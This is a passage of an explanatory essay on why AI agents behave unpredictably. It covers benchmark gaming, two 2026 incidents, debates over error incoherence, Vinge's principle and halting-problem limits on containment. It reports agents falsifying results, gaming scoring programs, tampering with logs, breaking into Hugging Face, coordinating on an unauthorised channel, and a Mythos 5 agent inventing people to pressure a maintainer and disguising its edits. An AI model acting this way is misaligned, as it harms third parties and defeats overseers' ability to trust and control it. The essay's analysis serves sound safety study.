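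Averaged over the models, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The training had included many coding problems, so the models may have learned specific tricks there, or they may have picked up a general way of reasoning that leads to tricks. The researchers could not tell which, because developers do not publish what models did during training. Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the data-entry task, and a model that cannot do a task cannot cheat at it. That explanation should not reassure Anna much, because an agent that can carry out more plans can also carry out more of the ones she would refuse.

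Longer reasoning had a weak effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less in at least one setting when it reasoned more. Claude models had their highest rates of gaming, or tied for them, with no reasoning. Long reasoning alone therefore does not explain gaming, and a little reasoning seems to have helped the Claude models avoid it.

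The researchers also tried two instructions meant to reduce gaming. One told the model what to do if a task was impossible, such as skipping it. In the data-entry setting, this cut the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%, but it worked less well in the programming settings. The other instruction forbade the particular trick. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect in the programming settings. Anna could not count on doing as well, because the researchers knew exactly which trick to forbid.

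The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the rates may be higher or lower for the leading models of late 2026. The tasks were also short, and none gave a model days to work with or access to other people's computers.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Newer models had both in July 2026, when agents in two sets of cybersecurity tests acted against real organisations. OpenAI ran one set, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran the other.

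OpenAI asked its agents to solve the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of the company's own research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

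Early reports described this as a search for the answers. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the benchmark. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while mapping what it could do.

A later investigation, carried out for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices, concluded instead that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.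 Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

Both accounts attribute the break-in to the pursuit of a benchmark score, and neither requires any intent to harm Hugging Face. They differ in whether a high score would have reflected correct answers. An agent that steals answers submits correct ones, whereas an agent that gets the scoring program to accept a cheat can score well without solving anything.

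CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the July incident, and that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the monitoring used in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, better monitoring could have prevented much of the damage, but the tendency that caused it would have remained.

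AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs, with seven models, in which an agent had to solve a challenge inside a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of these runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

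The agents were still trying to complete the challenge. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

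AISI's explanation resembles the story of Anna's journey. The institute had told the agents what to find but had not told them to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so no agent had to escape from anything. Some faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not establish to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were real rather than part of the exercise.

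Experts disagree about what these tests show. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the behaviour as the old problem of reward hacking in a permissive setting: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue obscures the decisions of the people who gave the agents their tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, points out that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. He says the developers still cannot prevent this, even with billions of dollars at stake.

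Mitchell is right that both incidents began with instructions to attack something, so they are poor evidence of what an agent would do when booking a flight. But the sales agents in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study were not told to hack, and some of them recorded false sales. Hobbhahn's point therefore holds up against Mitchell's objection better than the incidents alone do. Whether either incident was a loss of control is a separate question, since people stopped the AISI runs and could still study what the agents had done.

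### Pursuing the wrong thing or making a mess

All this evidence concerns systems that did something unintended and did it effectively. AI systems also fail by losing track of what they are doing, and some researchers think this will become the more common failure as tasks get harder.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

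error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the correct result, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one run to the next. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could have explained this. To check, they compared longer and shorter runs on the same science question or programming task. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although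 both groups were about equally successful.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

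Error-incoherence measures variation between runs, so a high score does not show that any one run lacks a purpose. On a task with a single test, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that passes in a share p of its runs has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p. A model that fails in one run out of ten scores 0.9, whatever it does in the failed run. If staying within bounds counts as passing, Mythos 5's nine bad runs out of 43 give an error-incoherence of 0.79, yet in the worst of these runs the agent pursued one aim through a long series of connected steps.

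*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by the paper's measure a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, and a rock as perfectly coherent. It also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence increased or stayed the same as models got larger. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the work measures only whether errors are consistent across runs, not within one, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion even if one accepts the measure.

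The two readings still lead to different expectations. If unintended behaviour comes from the pursuit of a score, it should usually raise that score, and the system should take the same shortcuts when it repeats the task. Closing one loophole should lead the system to another, and stronger search or more training should uncover more of them. Comparing several copies of the system would offer little protection, because they would favour the same shortcut. If failures are mostly incoherent, repeated runs should go wrong in different ways, most failures should not raise the score, and longer tasks should produce more of them. Comparing copies should help a great deal in that case. In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging the answers of several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. Agents that act in the world can seldom use this remedy,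 because actions such as sending an email cannot be averaged.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the first set of expectations. Hundreds of agents pursued the same goal for days, and a cheat that worked on one task also worked on the others. AISI's results are more mixed, because most runs stayed within bounds and one sustained effort accounted for most of the bad behaviour. Incident reports are also a biased sample, because an agent that loses track of its task and produces nonsense rarely breaks into anything. The known incidents would therefore be mostly purposeful even if purposeful failures were rare.

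Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, and they believe the scores on those tasks were essentially right. They divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what people wanted. More capable models may close the first gap and reduce their variance, but greater capability does not correct a badly chosen objective. They therefore worry that, where the objective is wrong, the second gap would come to account for most of the error. A more coherent agent would then be less likely to muddle Anna's booking and more likely to buy her the child's ticket.

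## What can and cannot be predicted about a better planner

Anna could not have guessed that her agent would book her a child's ticket, but she could have been fairly sure that whatever it booked would be cheap. When a planner is better than they are, people often know more about the result it will reach than about the next step it will take.

### Vinge's Principle

An author cannot give a character a cleverer plan than the author can think of. Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he had in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account of the letter.

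Vinge's Principle holds that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that a person who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. Programmers who want a program to play better than any human therefore have to give up predicting its exact moves.

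The principle does not hold in very simple games. In noughts and crosses, a person can learn the best reply to every position, so no machine can outplay her. The principle also covers only prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a second copy of a chess program could run it and see what it does. A reader of the Arbital article objected that people could do this without a copy, by working through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. In theory they could, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take 32 years, so the principle is partly about time, as Wiener's worry was.

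### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Ravi, a club player, is playing Deep Blue. Before each of its moves, he gives every legal move a probability. His forecasts could be well calibrated even if he knew nothing about chess. If there are 20 legal moves and he gives each one 5%, the moves he rates at 5% will occur 5% of the time, though the forecast won't be very useful.

RandomBlue is an imaginary chess opponent that picks each move at random, using the probabilities Ravi assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. In any position, then, his forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

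Suppose that Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen for no reason that Ravi can see. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice is good, meaning that it helps the player win more than any other move would. He also thinks that Deep Blue would make the sacrifice with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.001 if it is bad. His forecast for the sacrifice is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0909,

or 9.09%. RandomBlue makes the sacrifice 9.09% of the time too.

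If Deep Blue then makes the sacrifice, the chance that the move is good rises to 0.09 / 0.0909, or 99%. If RandomBlue makes it, the chance stays at 10%, because the lottery does not depend on whether the move is good. Ravi should expect to lose sooner than he thought if Deep Blue made the move, and to win sooner if RandomBlue did.

The two opponents differ in this way only because Ravi cannot calculate far enough ahead. If he could follow every line of play to the end, he would know whether the sacrifice was good, and his forecast would be 90% if it was and 0.1% if it wasn't. RandomBlue would then use those odds, so it would make the sacrifice about as often as Deep Blue in either case.

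Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event, which can be calculated as a KL divergence. Ravi's belief about whether the sacrifice is good shifts by 2.2 nats when Deep Blue makes it and doesn't shift when RandomBlue makes it, although he thought both were equally likely to do so. Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. That may be true of moves, but it is false of results, because a wider gap makes the winner easier to predict.

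The 99% figure depends on how much Ravi trusts Deep Blue's skill. If he thought it would make a bad sacrifice one time in ten rather than one time in a thousand, seeing the sacrifice would leave him at even odds (0.09 / 0.18). This matters for today's AI agents, whose errors often vary from run to run. When such an agent does something strange, it may have found a better plan or lost track of the task.

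Predicting the winner with confidence also requires a large gap in skill. According to *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3.5 points to 2.5. Someone who knew both players' strength beforehand would have been much less sure of that result than Ravi is of losing.

### Surprise when the goal is wrong

In Ravi's calculation, "good" means good for the player's goal. He can confidently predict that he will lose the game. Being able to predict an outcome confidently reassures people only if they want the outcome the planner is pursuing.

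Suppose Anna's agent has an odd way to get her into the pottery class, with the same probabilities as the queen sacrifice. Suppose also that half of the odd actions that work involve something she would refuse, such as taking a stranger's place. Before the agent chooses, there is a 5% chance that this action would work and involve something she would refuse. Once a skilled agent has chosen it, the chance is 49.5%. If an agent had picked it at random, the chance would still be 5%. Anna therefore has more reason to worry about a strange action when the agent is skilled. If the agent's goal had included everything she cared about, the same action would have been welcome.

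Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it to win at chess, but developers of AI agents often have to infer a goal from behaviour. Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions share a consequence that is easy to describe, an observer might treat that consequence as a goal and expect the agent to keep pursuing it. However, the same record can fit more than one goal. If every cheap journey the agent has found so far was also an honest one, its record fits "find the cheapest journey" and "find the cheapest honest journey" equally well. If a website then offers Anna a cheaper child's ticket, an agent with the first goal would book it and an agent with the second would not.

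### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper presents Vinge's Principle as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which Yampolskiy defines as a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

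A person does not have to be as smart as a system to predict its decisions, as the proof assumes. They could run a second copy of the system, or the system could truthfully tell them its plan. The proof therefore needs to be restricted, as Vinge's Principle is, to people who work out the decisions for themselves.

Even with that restriction, the proof refutes only the assumption that a person can predict every decision. It follows that she will get at least one wrong, but she may still get most of them right, and Yampolskiy accepts this. He claims that nobody can predict the decisions "precisely and consistently", and he says that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

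A forecast that is usually right may still fail when it matters. If Anna's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and she can predict 99% of them, ten will surprise her. An agent that is better than Anna at booking will mostly surprise her when it has found something she missed, rather than when the best action is obvious.

To control a planner, however, people need to know that it will not do certain things, and rarely need to know exactly what it will do. Ravi can't predict Deep Blue's next move, but he can predict with near certainty that it will not move a rook diagonally, because its programmers let it consider only legal moves. Being able to predict this does not make him any better at chess. Likewise, if Anna's agent has no access to her bank account, she can predict that it won't spend her savings, even if she doesn't know what it will do instead. Yampolskiy's proof does not apply to predictions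 of this sort, so his wider claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable needs a separate argument.

Research on agents that design other agents relies on the same distinction. An agent that builds a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will see, think or do. In the theory of tiling agents, which studies this problem, the designer may refer to the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action the successor takes will satisfy this condition", and not by specifying a particular action. Arbital describes the theory as an early attempt to formalise such reasoning, so it does not yet give developers a method they could apply to a language model.

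A more practical way for developers to predict that an agent will not take a forbidden action is to run it many times in a test environment and count how often it does. If it never does so in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. At that level of confidence, they need about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. It would have been misleading for the digital organisms that stopped replicating whenever they were tested, because they would have passed any number of runs.

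Some kinds of action are also easier to rule out than others. A program can check from the board whether a rook has moved diagonally, but whether an email will hurt somebody depends on who reads it and what happens next. Even if people can exclude moves that break the rules of chess, they may have no reliable way to exclude actions that hurt somebody.

### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the theory of computation in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will harm people.

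They build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Deciding this is called the halting problem. The standard proof assumes that such a procedure exists and uses it to construct a new program. The new program takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. It runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the new program is given its own text, the procedure's answer is wrong either way.

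Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the problem of predicting harm, which means showing that anyone who could solve the second could also solve the first:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker, Harm(R, D), which always stops and correctly answers whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms people. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anybody itself.
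3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore also answers whether T stops on I.
5. The checker would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, including inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. The paper calls such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Because no program can always predict harm, the paper concludes that nobody can write a procedure that contains every such machine.

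The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and its harmful action could be replaced with any other. If it printed the word "pottery" instead, the same steps would prove that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print "pottery". More generally, by Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the proof, which also uses a program that first runs an arbitrary program and produces the behaviour in question only if that program stops.

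The assumed ability to simulate any program does not distinguish a superintelligent machine from a person either. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". A disciplined office clerk would therefore meet that part of the definition, and he can harm people, as anyone can. His colleagues can still predict that he won't burn down the office this afternoon, because being able to carry out any computation does not mean he will carry out an arbitrary one.

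The assumption matters more for a system that does run whatever it receives. If Anna's agent downloaded programs from strangers and ran them with access to her accounts, nobody could predict its effects by studying the agent alone. She could still limit what any downloaded program can reach.

### What the halting argument leaves open

The theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, but that program may be different for each checker, so people may still be able to prove that the particular program they want to use is safe. Busy beavers illustrate this, although Alfonseca and colleagues use them to show how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but mathematicians have identified them for very small sizes. Larger sizes require ever more complicated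 methods.

Developers can also restrict the design. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building alignment into the architecture from the start and requiring every model to finish within a finite number of steps. The halting argument then no longer applies. If the program T inside HaltHarm may run for at most a million steps, a checker can run it for that long and see whether it has stopped.

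However, a limit on steps does not make a system safe. Anna's agent, for example, stops as soon as it has cancelled the stranger's booking. A finite limit also doesn't make checking practical, even though it removes the logical obstacle. Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could run any program on it until the program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, which is far too many to run through.

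Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence under such restrictions could not solve the problems people want it for, such as epidemics and poverty. This is a reasonable objection to verifying everything the system does, but engineers might still restrict one part of it. For example, a program that controls access to a laboratory's equipment could be simple enough to verify, even if the system requesting access is not.

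A checker also does not have to decide every case. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires a strategy that both stops harmful actions and allows all others. Without the second requirement, containment is easy in theory, because a checker could prevent all harm by blocking everything. A more useful checker would allow only the programs it could prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, provided that its proofs and its definition of harm were correct. Because of undecidability, it would also block some safe programs, and the useful work they could have done would be lost.

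Recent papers show that some of this loss is unavoidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends Alfonseca and colleagues' construction to gatekeepers that may abstain. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) reaches a similar result using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hasan proves that a fixed verifier that never approves a violation cannot certify all compliant behaviours of arbitrarily high complexity, however much computing power it has. Hasan therefore recommends that each case come with its own proof of compliance, so that people do not have to rely on one verifier to find a proof for everything.

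Neither result shows how many useful plans a cautious checker would block. The programs in such proofs are worst cases, and a checker might approve nearly all the plans people want or almost none, depending on the system and the task. If the most valuable plans are also the hardest to prove safe, people will be under pressure to approve plans without a proof.

A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty by checking each action instead of predicting what a whole program will do. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a researcher named Ray has worked out which rules a gate can enforce by inspecting an AI agent's tool requests before they take effect. Roughly, the gate can enforce a rule if it can tell from the actions so far that the agent has not broken it. A gate on Anna's agent could block every request to cancel a booking that is not in her name, without knowing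 anything about the agent's plan. It would not block harms that nobody had thought to describe. The halting argument does not address this problem, because it assumes that "harm" has a precise meaning.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as people like, though never zero. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war. They write that people cannot use computability theory to determine whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

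### Common subgoals

People can predict some of a planner's behaviour even if they do not know its goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. They could guess from metal pipes that the builders needed something hard that would keep its shape, and from superconducting cables that the machine moved electrical power efficiently. They could recognise good engineering without knowing what the machine was for.

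Instrumental convergence is the claim that planners with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Money, computing power, information and access to other systems all help with many tasks. So does continuing to run, since a planner that has been switched off cannot finish its work. Whether Anna wants a pottery class, a trip to Lisbon or a new flat, her agent would do better with her passwords and a larger budget. A planner that compares where its actions lead will therefore often prefer actions that secure these things, even if nobody told it to seek them.

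The break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern, because the internet access that OpenAI's agents gained on the way would have been useful for almost any task. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Yampolskiy's claim that instrumental goals are universal, and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, is too strong. A system whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to stay on, and one that has to use as little electricity as possible has a reason not to acquire more computers. How strongly an agent pursues such goals also depends on what its score leaves out. If Anna's agent already has a 99% chance of success, more resources can add at most one percentage point. The agent will usually stop there if its score also penalizes what it uses up to get them, but if the score counts only the chance of success, it may keep collecting them to gain another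 tenth of a point.

Arbital observes that people may be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals. This helps with control, because a company that cannot guess what its agents are trying to achieve can still watch for attempts to obtain passwords, money or computing time. But the strategies people can predict, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, also make an agent harder to stop.

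### Replies to Vinge's opaque wall

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to examine Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what will follow the arrival of superhuman minds. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 13 of them sent comments and that Vinge replied to them.

In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought people could narrow the possibilities by asking what a superintelligence's creators would value, because it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to fit those values. The world would then probably settle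 into one of a few states, each containing as much as possible of whatever its rulers valued.

Bostrom's first prediction is instrumental convergence on a very large scale, since matter and energy are useful for most goals. His prediction about values assumes that the system has the values its creators intended, and specification gaming gives reasons to doubt that. Even a person who knew which value a system would maximise might not be able to work out what the result would look like.

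The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and called it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions. He proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that people know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The planner's own foresight is also limited in chaotic systems, where tiny differences soon grow so large that no one can forecast the outcome.

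Physical limits still leave a planner many options. Neither taking a stranger's place in a pottery class nor the break-in at Hugging Face required breaking a law of physics. These limits are also least useful for predicting a planner's options where people's knowledge is patchy. Human psychology is the standard example. People keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another, so researchers consider it a likely domain for strong cognitive uncontainability.

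In the same exchange, Hal Finney (1998) accepted that the mental life of superhuman minds might be far beyond human imagination, but thought people could still predict some of their behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. Vinge (1998) replied in *Singularity* that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This claim is milder than his image of an opaque wall, and it is compatible with most of what his critics had said. It is also a claim about understanding, and people may fail to understand something even when they can predict it.

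### Predicting the whole without the parts

People predict many things without following the details. They know that a kettle will boil without tracking the water's molecules. For some processes, the only way to find out what they will do seems to be to run them step by step. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible.

Some systems can be predicted at a large scale even when their details cannot. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, showed this for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. They described the grids more coarsely, constructing new automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. Some of the original automata were irreducible, meaning that no shortcut could replace running them step by step, yet their coarse versions were predictable.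 This does not show that AI agents have a coarse description that is both accurate and useful.

A coarse forecast also helps only if the harm is large enough to appear in it. A company might correctly predict that its booking agent will satisfy 98% of customers, cost £2 a booking and finish most tasks within five minutes. That forecast would not include a man arriving at a studio to find that somebody has cancelled his place.

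## Whether people can understand a plan once they see it

People who cannot predict a plan may still see it before it takes effect. Anna could tell her agent to describe its plan and wait for her approval, but her approval would be worth much less if she could not understand the plan.

### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Suppose a woman in the tenth century wants a cooler house. She might move to a colder place or lead a stream through the living room. She would not think of an air conditioner, and she would not recognise one as a solution even if she saw the blueprint. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. To see why this works, she would have to know how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can drive a motor, which she could not learn by studying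 the blueprint.

The stream and the air conditioner illustrate the two forms of cognitive uncontainability. If a visitor suggested the stream to a woman who hadn't thought of it, the visitor would be uncontainable for her only in the weaker sense, because she would see at once that the idea was good. The air conditioner illustrates the strong form because, even if she knew exactly what the visitor was going to build, she would not expect it to work unless someone also told her more facts. Both forms depend on the observer and the domain. An engineer today understands the air conditioner's blueprint, and no system is uncontainable at noughts and crosses.

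A system can be uncontainable in the weaker sense without being more capable than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a less capable system can surprise people by searching part of the solution space that humans handle badly. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

The main argument for expecting strong uncontainability from advanced AI comes from history. People in the twentieth century had much the same brains as people in the tenth, yet they solved problems in ways their ancestors would not have recognised as solutions. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know every fact that matters. The argument is strongest in rich domains that people only partly understand, such as human psychology.

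However, centuries of experiments produced the knowledge that separates the two periods. An AI system trained on human text starts with roughly the facts people already have. It might notice something in published results that everyone has missed, or learn new facts from its own experiments. Experiments usually take time and equipment, so people would have some chance to learn the same facts if they kept records of the work and read them.

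The argument against strong uncontainability is that people know the rules of some domains, such as ordinary chemistry, very well. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe, also provides weak evidence against it. Faster-than-light travel would make this absence even harder to explain, so such travel is probably impossible even for the most capable planner.

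People can know all the rules of a game without knowing which plans work. In 2017, after losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo, the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes him, adds that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. The rules of a game also limit a system only while it cannot act outside the game. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a noughts-and-crosses program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

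### Missing facts, too many steps and ideas beyond human minds

People might fail to understand a plan because they lack facts, because it has too many steps to follow, or because it depends on an idea that no human can grasp. How much an explanation helps depends on which of these is the reason.

Missing facts are the easiest to supply. A time traveller could tell the woman that compressing air heats it, and she could confirm this by feeling a hand pump warm up. Electricity would take longer to explain, because she would need to learn many other facts first and could not easily test them all. Strong cognitive uncontainability, as defined above, is a lack of facts, so a good enough explanation can remove it.

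A plan can also be too long to follow even if every part is simple. Suppose Anna's agent proposes to free a place in the pottery class by writing to ten students in turn. Each student can reply in three ways, and the next message depends on the reply, so the plan can unfold in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. Reading them all at one a minute, day and night, would take Anna 41 days. An explanation helps if one reason covers all the cases, for example that the agent never asks anyone to give up a place for less than the price of the class. Otherwise, she has to check the cases herself or trust a tool to do it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about chess programs, whose sheer computing capacity players cannot learn from them.

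If human minds cannot grasp an idea at all, no explanation would help. The usual comparison is to a chimpanzee, which would not understand an air conditioner however patiently somebody taught it. A person who worked through a machine's calculations with pencil and paper might understand every step without understanding the idea.

Evidence that there are ideas people cannot understand is hard to find. A person who could describe such an idea would presumably understand it, and people who fail to learn an idea might still learn it from a better teacher. People, unlike chimpanzees, can also use language and mathematics to build complicated ideas out of simple ones. The best available test is to take a system that plays a game far better than any person and see whether people can learn the ideas it uses.

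### How researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of Schut's study, researchers searched the program for chess ideas that people do not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

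AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with tree search. When the network evaluates a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, z, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present.

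To find weights without choosing concepts in advance, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with sequences it had rated lower. They looked for weights that made v·z higher at each step of the preferred sequence than at the same step of the others, with as few non-zero weights as possible. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they looked for weights that made v·z lower.

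The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because they expected ideas learned late in training to be more complicated. Many of the weights they found still captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they filtered the results twice.

One filter tested whether another program could learn a concept. As the "student", Schut and colleagues chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

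The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts passed both filters.

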